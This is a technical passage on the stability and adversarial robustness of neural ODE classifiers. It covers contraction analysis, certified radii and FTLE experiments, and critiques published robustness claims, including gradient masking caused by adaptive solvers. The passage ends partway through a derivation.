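In the linear system $\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + 10x_2$, $\dot{x}_2 = -x_2$, both eigenvalues are −1, so every perturbation eventually decays to zero. However, some perturbations grow first. A perturbation that starts at $(0, 1)$ becomes $(10\,t\,e^{-t},\; e^{-t})$, because the second coordinate adds to the first while it decays. At $t = 1$ the perturbation is $(3.68, 0.37)$, about 3.7 times its initial size, and it stays above its initial size until about $t = 3.6$. A classifier that reads the state at $T = 1$ therefore does so when this perturbation is near its largest.

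The symmetric part of $J$ has eigenvalues 4 and −6, so $\mu = 4$, and the bound on perturbation growth at $t = 1$ is $e^4 \approx 55$. This bound holds but is about 15 times larger than the greatest actual growth, because no perturbation stays in the direction of fastest growth. The eigenvalues of $J$ itself don't indicate that perturbations can grow at all.

The same system can be contracting when distance is measured in different units. If we multiply the second coordinate by 10 before measuring distance, the entry 10 in the matrix becomes 1 and $\mu$ falls to −0.5. Converting back to ordinary length introduces a factor of up to 10, so the guaranteed bound is $10\,e^{-0.5t}$, or 6.1 at $t = 1$. *Shaping state and time-dependent convergence rates in non-linear control and observer design* (2010) also allows for initial overshoots in ordinary distance when a system contracts in another metric.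 Because contraction depends on the norm, the norm should be stated whenever a model is described as contracting.

Eigenvalues are even less reliable when the Jacobian changes along the trajectory. Suppose it alternates between $J$ and its transpose, spending one time unit on each. Both matrices have only the eigenvalue −1, yet the most sensitive perturbation grows about 13.8-fold in each two-unit cycle. If each matrix acts for four time units instead, perturbations shrink by nearly half per cycle in the long run.

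In *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, Haber and Ruthotto (2017) called the ODE behind a residual network stable if no eigenvalue of its Jacobian ever has a positive real part and the weight matrix $K(t)$ changes slowly enough. They also referred readers to a more accurate condition. However, slowly changing weights do not ensure a slowly changing Jacobian, because the slopes of the activation function also vary as the state moves.

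They then replaced the Jacobian by $K$ itself, on the ground that activation slopes are never negative. This step fails for general weights. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -3 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues with real part −0.5, but slopes of 1 and 0.1 turn its second row into $(0.2, -0.2)$ and the real part into +0.4. The replacement is valid for antisymmetric weights, where $K^{\top} = -K$, and these are what Haber and Ruthotto recommended.

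Their reason concerned learning. In a two-dimensional example with ten layers and $h = 0.1$, weights with eigenvalues of 2 pushed nearby inputs apart, and weights with eigenvalues of −2 erased the differences between inputs. Antisymmetric weights rotated the states and roughly preserved their distances. This rotation does not shrink an adversarial perturbation, and Euler's method slightly enlarges it, by about 5% over the ten steps if we ignore the activation function.

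A follow-up, *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017), presents an eigenvalue condition as sufficient for stability and lists adversarial attacks among the disturbances an unstable network would amplify. *Structure preserving deep learning*, however, warns that an eigenvalue analysis may lead to wrong conclusions when the vector field depends on time.

### The stability theorem for skew-symmetric blocks

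Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, based an image classifier called SONet on a theorem of this kind. Each of its ODE blocks has a state $u = (x, z)$, where $x$ starts at the block's input and $z$ ends as its output. The state obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \sigma\big((A - \gamma I)\,u\big), \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -W^{\top} \\ W & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

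where $A$ is skew-symmetric (another word for antisymmetric) and $\gamma$ is a small positive damping factor. Their Theorem 3.1 states that if $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, then for every output tolerance there is an input radius that works for all integration times.

In the proof, the Jacobian is $D(A - \gamma I)$, where $D$ contains the activation slopes. It has the same eigenvalues as $D^{1/2}(A - \gamma I)D^{1/2}$, and these have negative real parts. The proof's conclusion that $\|u(t)\| \le \|u(0)\|$ does not follow from this, because the Jacobian is non-normal, like the matrix with the entry 10, and varies with the state. Even if the inequality were true, it would bound the norm of one state, whereas the theorem concerns the distance between two.

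A block with one-dimensional $x$ and $z$ shows both problems. Let $W = 10$ and $\sigma = \tanh$, and let the damping be negligible:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \tanh(-10z), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \tanh(10x).$$

The proof allows $z$ to start equal to $x$. If both start at 1, then by $t = 1$, $x$ is close to 0 and $z$ is 1.93, so the length of the state has grown from 1.41 to 1.93 and the inequality fails. The block also triples the difference between inputs of 0.50 and 0.51, giving outputs of 0.50 and 0.53 at $t = 1$. This agrees with a remark in *Structure preserving deep learning* that skew-symmetric weights can still give a positive growth rate. In this example, the logarithmic norm can reach 5 for slopes between 0 and 1.

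The missing piece is a term for the changing coordinates. *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis* states the contraction theorem for differences measured as $\Theta\xi$, where the matrix $\Theta$ may vary along the trajectory. For real matrices, the relevant Jacobian is then

$$F = \left(\dot\Theta + \Theta J\right)\Theta^{-1}.$$

Choosing $\Theta = D^{-1/2}$ turns the second term into Huang and colleagues' matrix $D^{1/2}(A - \gamma I)D^{1/2}$, whose symmetric part is $-\gamma D$. The first term is $-\tfrac12 \dot D D^{-1}$, which is positive whenever an activation slope is falling. In the block with $W = 10$, the first term comes close to 10 after $x$ passes through 0, while the damping term never exceeds $\gamma$.

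For activation functions with $\sigma(0) = 0$, such as tanh, a different argument rescues part of the theorem. Let $v = (A - \gamma I)u$ and $V = \sum_i S(v_i)$, where $S$ is the integral of $\sigma$ from 0. Because $A$ is skew-symmetric,

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \sigma(v)^{\top}(A - \gamma I)\,\sigma(v) = -\gamma\,\|\sigma(v)\|^2.$$

$V$ decreases until the state reaches 0, so all trajectories converge to 0, and each input has a positive radius that works for all times. This radius shrinks to 0 as the damping $\gamma$ approaches 0. At $\gamma = 0$, the one-dimensional block oscillates with a period that depends on the size of the oscillation, so two nearby trajectories eventually drift out of phase however close they start. With larger $\gamma$ or longer integration, states of all classes move towards the same point.

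The theorem therefore cannot explain accuracy under an attack of a given size. Huang and colleagues themselves attributed most of SONet's apparent robustness to gradient masking.

### From a growth rate to a certified radius

A bound on $\mu$ does give a number. Let the readout compute the score of class $k$ as $w_k \cdot x(T) + b_k$, and suppose that class $i$ wins over class $j$ by a margin $m$. If a perturbation shifts the end state by $\Delta$, the margin changes by $(w_i - w_j)\cdot\Delta$, which is at most $\|w_i - w_j\|\,\|\Delta\|$ in size. Class $j$ cannot overtake class $i$ as long as $\|\Delta\| < m/\|w_i - w_j\|$. Since $\|\Delta\|$ is at most $e^{\mu T}$ times the shift in the initial state, the prediction is safe from class $j$ for all initial shifts shorter than

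$$r = \frac{m}{\|w_i - w_j\|}\; e^{-\mu T}.$$

The smallest $r$ over all the other classes is a certified radius in feature space. Dividing it by $K$, the extractor's Lipschitz constant, gives a certified radius in pixel space. For a margin of 2, $\|w_i - w_j\| = 1.414$ and $T = 1$, the radii are as follows.

| $\mu$ | Stretching allowed, $e^{\mu T}$ | Radius in feature space | Radius in pixels if $K = 10$ |
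|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | 3.84 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.86 | 0.086 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 0.026 | 0.0026 |

These are Euclidean lengths. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.086 covers changes of up to about 0.4 brightness levels in every pixel value, whereas the usual attack budget is eight levels.

The same reasoning applies to any network with a known Lipschitz constant. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give the certified Euclidean radius as the margin divided by $L\sqrt2$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the whole map from input to scores. The factor $\sqrt2$ appears because one score can fall while another rises. For a neural ODE, $L$ is at most $K e^{\mu T}$ times the norm of the readout matrix. Brau and colleagues stress that such a certificate shows that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct, since a classifier that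 is confidently wrong at an input stays wrong throughout the certified ball.

The feature extractor can cancel the flow's contraction. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) studies a network that applies a weight matrix $A_1$ before a flow with $T = 1$, and finds the network contractive if $\|A_1\|\,e^{\mu} < 1$. A flow with $\mu = -1$ can thus offset an extractor norm of up to about 2.7. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard (*LiST*, 2026), so in practice people bound it by multiplying the constants of the layers. For their CIFAR-10 model, De Marinis and colleagues multiply $e^{\mu T}$ by the norms of three convolutional layers, and any overestimate from those norms reduces the certified radius by the same factor.

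Using the worst-case $\mu$ also makes the certified radius smaller than it needs to be. In the bistable example, with $\mu = 1$ and $T = 5$, initial states at 0.05 and 0.5 both get a certified radius of 0.0067, far less than their true distances to the decision boundary. A small certified radius is therefore not evidence that an attack exists, and methods that compute certificates for trained networks try to bring the radius closer to the true distance.

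### Contraction allows only one attractor

The table's rows all share the same margin, but a contracting flow makes a given margin harder to reach. A contracting flow also rules out the arrangement with one valley per class. The table therefore doesn't show that designers should make $\mu$ as negative as possible.

An autonomous system is one whose vector field does not depend on time. If such a system is globally contracting, it has exactly one equilibrium and every trajectory converges to it, as Coogan and Arcak (2013) recall in *A note on norm-based Lyapunov functions via contraction analysis*. It cannot have two equilibria, because trajectories resting at them would stay the same distance apart, whereas contraction requires the distance to shrink. *Verifying $k$-Contraction without Computing $k$-Compounds* (2022) notes that a system with more than one equilibrium is not contracting in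 any norm. When the vector field depends on time, a contracting system need not have an equilibrium, but *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) shows that all its trajectories still converge to a single trajectory.

A contracting classifier must therefore tell the classes apart before the differences vanish. The earlier example of simple decay, $dx/dt = -x$ with a threshold of 0.1 at $T = 1$, does this. For an input of 1, the end state exceeds the threshold by 0.268, and multiplying by $e$ gives a certified radius of 0.73, exactly the distance to the decision boundary. The certificate is tight because the flow shrinks all differences at the same rate, but the flow has not moved the boundary further from the input. To keep the same boundary at $T = 5$, the readout would need a threshold of 0.0018, and small numerical errors could then change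 the predicted class.

Non-expansion also restricts which functions the flow can learn. If two images of different classes have initial states 0.1 apart, their end states are at most 0.1 apart, and with a readout where $\|w_i - w_j\| = 1.414$, their score differences are at most 0.14 apart. Larger readout weights would raise the margin, but they also appear in the denominator of $r$, so the radius would stay the same. An extractor that spreads the classes out can move the initial states further apart, but this makes $K$ larger.

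Non-expansive models have also been less accurate in experiments. De Marinis and colleagues report 90.2% accuracy on clean MNIST images for a model with the non-expansive field $-A^{\top}\sigma(Ax + b)$, against 97.7% for an ordinary neural ODE. Guglielmi and colleagues had earlier found 93.2% against 97.1%. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of non-expansion, because the models' vector fields differ in form as well as in growth rate. De Marinis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a moderate positive $\mu$ is a better target than contraction.

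Another option is to require contraction only in separate regions. *Notes on stable learning with piecewise-linear basis functions* (Lohmiller, Gassert and Slotine, 2018) states the theorem for an invariant set, which trajectories never leave. If the system contracts in such a set, all trajectories that start there converge to each other. In the bistable example, the states above 0.6 form one such set and the states below −0.6 form another. For a start at 1, the first set certifies a radius of 0.4, compared with 0.0067 from the global bound. The flow must expand somewhere between the two sets for both equilibria to exist, and neither set gives a guarantee for a start at 0.05.

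A weaker property than contraction, called 2-contraction, requires areas to shrink but not lengths, and it allows several equilibria. *A sufficient condition for 2-contraction of a feedback interconnection* (2024) restates the known result that every bounded solution of a time-invariant 2-contractive system converges to the set of equilibria. *Contraction and $k$-contraction in Lurie systems with applications to networked systems* (2022) gives the example of a Hopfield network, a recurrent network that can store patterns as stable states. The network has several equilibria, so it is not contracting in any norm, but it is 2-contractive and all its trajectories settle.

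A perturbed input can change class even when every trajectory settles. The earlier planar version of the bistable equation becomes 2-contractive if its second coordinate obeys $dy/dt = -2y$. The two eigenvalues of the Jacobian, $1 - 3x^2$ and $-2$, then always sum to at most −1, so every small area shrinks. The earlier shift of 0.06 still changes the class.

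## Experiments that follow the trajectories

A neural ODE has a state at every moment, so researchers can run a trained model on an input and a slightly altered copy and record how the distance between the two states changes over time. If the input has only two coordinates, they can do this for a grid of points covering the region of interest and draw the decision boundary over the result.

### FTLE maps of the two-moons models

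Kuehn and Wöhrer made such maps for the two-moons data, two classes of points that form interlocking crescents. They trained on 4,000 points, using each directly as an initial state. The models used tanh activations and Euler steps of 0.1 up to $T = 10$. Smaller steps and higher-order solvers left the dynamics qualitatively the same, which suggests that the models behave as genuine differential equations. The readout is an affine map $Ax + b$ to two numbers, and the model predicts the class whose label, $(0, 1)$ or $(0, -1)$, is nearer.

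One model is autonomous, with a single vector field that passes the state through two hidden layers of five units. The other is piecewise constant in time. It applies five simpler fields of the form $\sigma(W_k x + b_k)$ in turn, each for two time units, so a trajectory can return to a point and leave in a new direction.

In both models, the starting points with the highest FTLE form a narrow ridge along the curved decision boundary. The ridge and the boundary do not quite coincide, which Kuehn and Wöhrer attribute to the readout, because the FTLE is calculated without it. In the bistable equation $dx/dt = x - x^3$ at $T = 5$, for example, the FTLE peaks at a start of 0. Moving the readout's threshold from 0 to 0.5 leaves the peak in place but moves the decision boundary to a start of 0.0039. The boundary moves so little because the flow stretches differences between starting points more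 than a hundredfold there. With simple decay, $dx/dt = -x$, the FTLE is −1 everywhere, so there is no ridge, although the readout still creates a boundary. A ridge along the boundary is therefore a sign that the flow, and not just the readout, separates the classes.

The smaller of the two exponents is positive along the ridge of the autonomous model, so small differences grow in every direction. It is negative in the piecewise-constant model, where differences grow in one direction and shrink in the other, as they do near a saddle point.

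Kuehn and Wöhrer also conclude that most of the separation happens early in the dynamics, partly because the autonomous model has its largest FTLEs over short initial intervals. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the FTLE is an average rate. An exponent of 1 over two time units gives a total stretching of 7.4-fold, while an exponent of 0.5 over ten time units gives 148-fold.

Their FTLE maps for the remaining time are more convincing. For the piecewise-constant model, they computed the FTLE from time $t$ to $T$ at the states' positions at time $t$. The ridge starts curved and becomes almost straight, mostly in the first two time units, through a spiralling motion. Once it is straight, a linear readout could nearly separate the classes, so the early fields perform the nonlinear part of the separation and the later ones mainly push the classes further apart. The autonomous model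 behaves similarly, although its ridge takes about half the total time to reach its full curved shape.

### A penalty on large exponents

If strong stretching near the boundary makes a classifier fragile, training might discourage it. Kuehn and Wöhrer added a penalty to the training loss,

$$\gamma\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\{\lambda_{\max}([0, T_1], x_i),\ \delta\},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}([0, T_1], x_i)$ is the FTLE of training point $x_i$ up to time $T_1$. For the autonomous model they set the weight $\gamma$ to 2 and the threshold $\delta$ to 0.05. Lowering an exponent that is already below the threshold does not reduce the loss. Over the whole interval, the threshold corresponds to stretching by a factor of 1.65, and over the first two time units to a factor of 1.11.

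With $T_1 = T = 10$, the exponents fell by similar amounts almost everywhere and the trajectories became shorter, but the predictions hardly changed because the readout compensated. For example, if every end state shrinks to half its size and the readout matrix $A$ doubles, the scores and their sensitivity to input changes stay the same, but every FTLE falls by $\ln 2/10$, or about 0.07. A lower FTLE therefore does not show that a classifier is more robust unless the readout is also considered.

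With $T_1 = 2$, the ridge around the origin disappeared and the low-confidence band, where the model's confidence in either class is within 0.1 of one half, became wider. The model still separated the two classes. For the piecewise-constant model, Kuehn and Wöhrer used a weight of 20 and $T_1 = 6$, which covers three of the five fields (their text counts two), and the band also widened. They estimate that the computation needed for the penalty's gradient grows with the square of $T_1$, so penalising only the first two time units would take about a twenty-fifth as much computation as penalising all ten.

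Kuehn and Wöhrer say that the early penalty improves adversarial robustness, but they ran no attack and did not measure how far the data lie from the boundary. They infer robustness from the wider low-confidence band, which can widen without the boundary moving. In the bistable equation with labels −1 and 1, if confidence is measured by the end state's relative distances from the labels, the band consists of the starts that end within 0.2 of 0. Shortening $T$ from 5 to 1 widens it from 0.0014 to 0.075 on each side of the boundary. The boundary stays at 0, so an attacker needs the same shift as before.

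The wider band makes confident mistakes near the boundary rarer, and Kuehn and Wöhrer suggest that it could make attacks easier to detect. To detect them this way, the classifier would have to reject low-confidence inputs, including some clean ones. In the example, the unperturbed start at 0.05 falls inside the wider band. A large enough perturbation can also carry an input across the band to a confident wrong answer.

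### Following an attack through an image classifier

Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness to Adversarial Examples of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*, tracked how real attacks affected a model's continuous state. They compared a residual network with two neural ODEs. The mixed model replaces the last six of the residual network's eight blocks with one ODE block. The ODE-only model has a single convolutional layer before its ODE block, so nearly all the image processing happens in that block. Both ODE models run from time 0 to 1 with an adaptive Runge–Kutta solver.

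The attack was PGD with at most ten steps, applied only to test images the model had classified correctly. The table gives clean errors and the share of attacks that succeeded under $\ell_\infty$ budgets, with a solver tolerance of $10^{-4}$.

| | Residual network | Mixed model | ODE-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: parameters | 0.60 million | 0.22 million | 0.08 million |
| MNIST: clean error | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
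| MNIST: attack success at 0.05 | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| MNIST: attack success at 0.1 | 32% | 31% | 12% |
| MNIST: attack success at 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10: parameters | 7.92 million | 2.02 million | 1.20 million |
| CIFAR-10: clean error | 7.3% | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10: attack success at 0.01 | 81% | 79% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10: attack success at 0.03 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Carrara and colleagues concluded that neural ODEs are "natively more robust" than residual networks. The table supports this only for small budgets, and mainly for the ODE-only model. The mixed model, which also contains an ODE block, is almost as easy to attack as the residual network. The ODE-only model also differs from the other two in size and feature extractor, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the differential equation. On CIFAR-10, attacks with a budget of 0.03, slightly below the common 8/255,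 fooled all three models on essentially every image.

They also report results for budgets labelled $\ell_2$, but these cannot be Euclidean lengths. A change of Euclidean length 0.05 alters no pixel by more than 0.05, so an $\ell_\infty$ attack with the same budget should succeed at least as often. On MNIST, however, the $\ell_2$ attack succeeded on 52% of the residual network's images and the $\ell_\infty$ attack on 4%. The figures would make sense if the $\ell_2$ budget were a root-mean-square change per pixel, which would make 0.05 equivalent to a Euclidean length of 1.4.

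To follow the perturbation, they ran the ODE-only model on each clean image and its attacked version and computed

$$\Delta h(t) = \|h(t) - h_{\mathrm{adv}}(t)\|_2,$$

where $h$ and $h_{\mathrm{adv}}$ are the two states, and then averaged over the test set. The main result is that the average distance is smaller when the solver tolerance is looser. Attacks also succeed less often then (28% instead of 73% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, with the tolerance raised to 1), though stronger attacks would have to show whether this is real robustness. Each curve uses attacks made at its own tolerance, so the curves do not follow the same perturbations through different solvers.

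The abstract contains a further promise, to "pinpoint the part of the internal dynamics that is most responsible for the misclassification". The results do not include such a part, and an average distance could not identify one. On MNIST, the state consists of 64 feature maps of 14 by 14 values, 12,544 numbers in all, and the readout begins by averaging each map to a single number. A difference that averages to zero within each map can be very large without affecting the class, while a smaller one that shifts the averages towards another class may cause the misclassification.

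A more informative measurement would track only the part of the difference between the clean and attacked trajectories that changes the gap between the correct score and the highest wrong one. Even that would not prove that this part caused the error, because later dynamics can turn a harmless difference into a harmful one. Stronger evidence would come from removing part of the difference at time $t$, solving the equation forward to $T$, and checking whether the correct class returns. Comparison with random perturbations of the same size would show which changes are specific to attacks.

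### Classifiers with planted attractors

A classifier with one planted equilibrium per class is easier to inspect, because the states its trajectories should reach are known before training. In SA-nODE, each pixel has two preferred values, $-a$ and $a$. Marino and colleagues planted the pattern for each class by making it an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 0, of the matrix $A$ that couples the pixels. At such a pattern, every pixel is at one of its preferred values and the coupling contributes nothing, so the state does not change.

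A small deviation from the pattern along an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ changes at the rate $-8\gamma a^2 + \lambda/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pixels and $\gamma$ here is the strength of the pull towards the preferred values. Training keeps every eigenvalue low enough for this rate to be negative, which makes all the planted patterns asymptotically stable, though the size of their basins is unknown.

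Pacifico and colleagues fixed only the positions of the equilibria and found that ordinary training can make them stable. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey images of clothing, they started one model with all 7,840 eigenvalues at its ten equilibria on the unstable side. After 80 passes through the training data, all of them were on the stable side and test accuracy was 87.5%. In five CIFAR-10 models with a convolutional feature extractor, all 50 planted equilibria were stable after training. These models averaged 84.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for a conventional classifier of the same size.

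A stable equilibrium may still attract none of the data it was meant for. In the planar task with a disk inside a ring, the disk's points never reached their planted equilibrium. They converged instead to an unplanned stable equilibrium that formed inside the disk. The model still classified most of them correctly, because this equilibrium was closer to the disk's planted equilibrium than to the ring's. When Pacifico and colleagues moved the disk's planted equilibrium far enough away to rule this out, average accuracy fell from 93.4% to 77.6%. *Train Stochastic Non Linear Coupled ODEs to Classify and Generate* (2025) uses unplanned attractors. Combinations of planted patterns can serve as additional destinations, so four planted patterns are enough for ten digit classes.

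The published attack tests on planted-attractor classifiers use random corruption. *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers* either replaces a share of the pixels with random values or adds random noise to all of them, though it calls these tests adversarial. A version of the model with internal noise that fades near the planted attractors was more robust to both kinds of corruption than the noiseless version. Its accuracy on clean MNIST images was between 97.2% and 98.0%, depending on the noise level, compared with 97.2% for the noiseless version.

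An optimised attack is a far harder test than random noise, and a model that withstands heavy noise can still fail under a small attack. Suppose a classifier is sensitive to one direction in which all 784 pixels of an MNIST image have equal weight. Random noise between $-p$ and $p$ in each pixel typically moves the image by about $0.58p$ along this direction. An attacker with the same limit per pixel can change every pixel by $p$, choosing each sign to match the direction, and so move the image by $28p$, about 48 times as far.

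Marino and colleagues tested which directions of change affect classification in the model trained on letters with 30% noise. They wrote the letter A as a combination of the eigenvectors of the matrix $A$ and disturbed the coefficients one at a time. Only a few of these disturbances could cause a misclassification. When they disturbed almost 70% of the coefficients at once with the strongest Gaussian noise they tried, the error rose by no more than 5%. An attacker would target the remaining, sensitive coefficients. The experiment did not search for the smallest harmful combination of changes, so it gives no estimate of robust accuracy.

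### From the plane to images

Two-dimensional experiments can show that a mechanism occurs in trained models, and a single example can refute a general claim. The whole-interval penalty example shows that lower exponents do not always make the decision boundary safer, and the disk example shows that a correct label does not imply convergence to the intended attractor. These examples do not show how often either happens with images.

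A map with 100 grid points per axis needs 10,000 trajectories for two-dimensional inputs and $10^{1568}$ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. For images, researchers can therefore compute finite-time Lyapunov exponents only at selected inputs or on thin slices of the input space. Kuehn and Wöhrer left this case to future work and expected that a penalty for images would have to cover several of the largest exponents instead of only the largest.

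The geometry of the class regions may also differ between the two-moons task and images. Training points cover most of the relevant region in the two-moons task, so they largely determine where the boundary runs, but photographs and digits occupy a tiny part of pixel space. *Network Dynamics-Based Framework for Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2025) examined the regions around digit images within which noise did not change the class. In a three-dimensional projection, most of these regions were separate, even for images of the same digit, and further out the classes mixed in a fractal-like pattern. The networks were conventional deep networks, and a projection can distort distances, so the result does not establish that neural ODEs have the same geometry. If they do, an image could have wrong classes nearby in many directions, rather than across a single smooth curve as in the two-moons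 task.

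## Image tests of neural ODEs and what stronger attacks found

The claim that neural ODEs resist adversarial attacks without special training comes mainly from image benchmarks. Yan and colleagues compared neural ODEs with convolutional networks (CNNs) in matched pairs. The networks in each pair had the same feature extractor and readout and about the same number of parameters, roughly 140,000 for MNIST. Between the extractor and readout, one network had an ODE block, solved with ten Euler steps of 0.1, and the other had a residual block. The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImgNet10 (ten classes from ImageNet). They measured accuracy only on images that the network had classified correctly before the perturbation.

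| Data | Training images | Attack and budget | CNN | Neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | clean | FGSM, 0.3 | 24.0% | 42.1% |
| SVHN | clean | FGSM, 5/255 | 13.7% | 43.0% |
| ImgNet10 | clean | FGSM, 5/255 | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | clean | FGSM, 8/255 | 24.3% | 31.2% |
| MNIST | clean and noisy | PGD, 0.2 | 32.9% | 64.7% |
| SVHN | clean and noisy | PGD, 5/255 | 14.0% | 27.2% |
| ImgNet10 | clean and noisy | FGSM, 5/255 | 40.9% | 42.0% |
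| ImgNet10 | clean and noisy | PGD, 5/255 | 11.2% | 12.3% |

The neural ODE is more accurate than the CNN in every row, but the margin varies widely. On SVHN under FGSM, it was three times as accurate. On ImgNet10, adding images with Gaussian noise to the training set cut its lead under the same attack from 7.7 points to 1.1. The CNN's accuracy there had a standard deviation of 1.8 points over three training runs, so the 1.1-point lead may be chance.

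When trained on clean SVHN images, the neural ODEs also handled random noise better than the CNNs, classifying 78.2% of images correctly against 60.9% when the noise had a standard deviation of 35 brightness levels. Flawed gradients cannot explain this result, because adding noise requires no gradient. However, random noise does not test how the models perform against an attacker who picks the most damaging direction in which to change each image.

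In an appendix, Yan and colleagues ran another MNIST comparison that also matched the number of times each network evaluates its layers. The neural ODE took 20 Euler steps of 0.05, and the CNN applied one residual block 20 times with the same weights. Under FGSM at 0.3, the neural ODE's accuracy was 53.4% and the CNN's was 49.7%, so the lead was less than 4 points instead of 18. Repeating the block roughly doubled the CNN's accuracy. The two networks are almost identical, except that the neural ODE adds $0.05\,f$ to the state at each step where the CNN adds $f$, and the neural ODE also receives the time as an input. Most of the original lead on MNIST therefore seems to come from repeated evaluation with shared weights, which a residual network can also use.

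### A claim of natural robustness

Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020) made a much stronger claim in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*. Their neural ODE, trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images, kept 59.06% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Three adversarially trained residual networks kept between 41.61% and 44.72%. The neural ODE's accuracy on clean images was only 69.94%, compared with 89.60% for an ordinary residual network.

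Chu and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that an input difference grows by a factor of at most $(1 + hK)^n$ over $n$ Euler steps of size $h$, where $K$ is a Lipschitz constant. This bound holds for any step size, including 1, although they argue that a residual network loses its protection because its step size is 1. The bound is also too loose to be useful for their own model, which integrates to time 500 on CIFAR-10. Even with $K$ as low as 0.1, it allows the difference to grow by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

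The reported accuracies show that the attacks failed. On MNIST, accuracy under FGSM was 97.50%, 97.46%, 97.52% and 97.48% at budgets of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every digit into the same uniform grey image. The classifier must give that image a single label, so it can be right for only one of the ten digits, or about 11% of the test set. True robust accuracy at 0.5 can't exceed that, yet the model scored 97.48% under FGSM and 75.23% under PGD. The PGD attack was also too short, since its 40 steps of 0.01 cover only 0.4 in a region that is 1.0 wide.

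The flat FGSM results suggest that the gradient was exactly zero for many images, and FGSM leaves such images unchanged at any budget. Convergence over a long integration time could cause this. A flow that shrinks small differences at a rate of only 0.21 reduces a gradient by a factor of more than $10^{45}$ by time 500, and single-precision arithmetic rounds the result to zero.

Chu and colleagues tried one attack that needs no gradients. The Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then reduces the alteration while keeping the image misclassified. It had almost no effect on MNIST, but it used only 1,000 queries per image, which is few for this kind of search. On CIFAR-10 the neural ODE failed against the attack, although it did better than the residual network for larger perturbations.

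### Huang and colleagues' attacks on their own model

Huang and colleagues, who had designed a neural ODE to be robust, provide the clearest evidence against natural robustness. They tested SONet, in which every block is skew-symmetric, and a version that needs less computation, in which a skew-symmetric ODE block replaces only the first layer of a ten-layer residual network. In both, they set the damping factor to zero, although their stability theorem requires it to be positive. They trained both on clean CIFAR-10 images and used the solver Dopri5, an adaptive fifth-order Runge–Kutta method, with a very loose tolerance of 0.1. For comparison, they trained a residual network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. The table gives the accuracies of the larger, 64-channel versions at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

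| | Skew-symmetric first block | SONet | Residual network with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.57% | 89.36% | 76.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 62.35% | 61.62% | 45.24% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 55.43% | 24.25% | 44.70% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 11.20% | 39.77% |
| SPSA (no gradients) | 11.68% | 15.10% | 65.97% |

The model with one ODE block was more accurate than the adversarially trained network on both clean images and images attacked with 20-step PGD. However, it misclassified every image under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so its robust accuracy at this budget is 0%.

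The SPSA results point to gradient masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists as one sign of healthy gradients that gradient-based attacks do better than gradient-free ones, since an attacker with the gradient has more information than one who must estimate it from random trials. The TRADES network fits this pattern, with 45.24% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 65.97% under SPSA. Against the model with one ODE block, however, SPSA was by far stronger than PGD.

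Huang and colleagues then varied the solver, using a larger residual network as the base for the skew-symmetric block. They also tested an unmodified neural ODE. They trained each model with the solver shown.

| Solver | Skew-symmetric first block: PGD, 20 / 1,000 steps | Unmodified neural ODE: PGD, 20 / 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, step size 1 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Runge–Kutta (4th order), step size 1 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
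| Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 71.20% / 63.20% | 42.69% / 13.14% |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.01 | 64.66% / 46.40% | 37.20% / 8.36% |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 63.87% / 46.20% | 36.19% / 7.75% |

With two other adaptive solvers, the skew-symmetric block's accuracy under 20-step PGD was between 57% and 68%. Clean accuracy hardly depended on the solver. Models seemed robust only with adaptive steps, with or without the skew-symmetric design, so neither the stability theorem nor continuous dynamics as such can explain the effect. Huang and colleagues concluded that adaptive step sizes mask the gradient.

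### How adaptive steps disturb the gradient

Dopri5 estimates the error of each step from two candidates for the next state, $y$ of fifth order and $\hat{y}$ of fourth order:

$$\mathrm{err} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{y_i - \hat{y}_i}{s_i}\right)^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of state coordinates, and $s_i$ is the error that the tolerance allows in coordinate $i$. The solver accepts the step if $\mathrm{err} \le 1$ and repeats it otherwise. In both cases, it multiplies the old step size by about $0.9\,(1/\mathrm{err})^{1/5}$, within fixed limits, to get the next one.

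Changing a pixel changes the initial state, and with it the error estimate and the step sizes. The computed end state therefore depends on the image $u$ in two ways, directly and through the steps $h$. If we write it as $F(u, h(u))$, its derivative has two terms:

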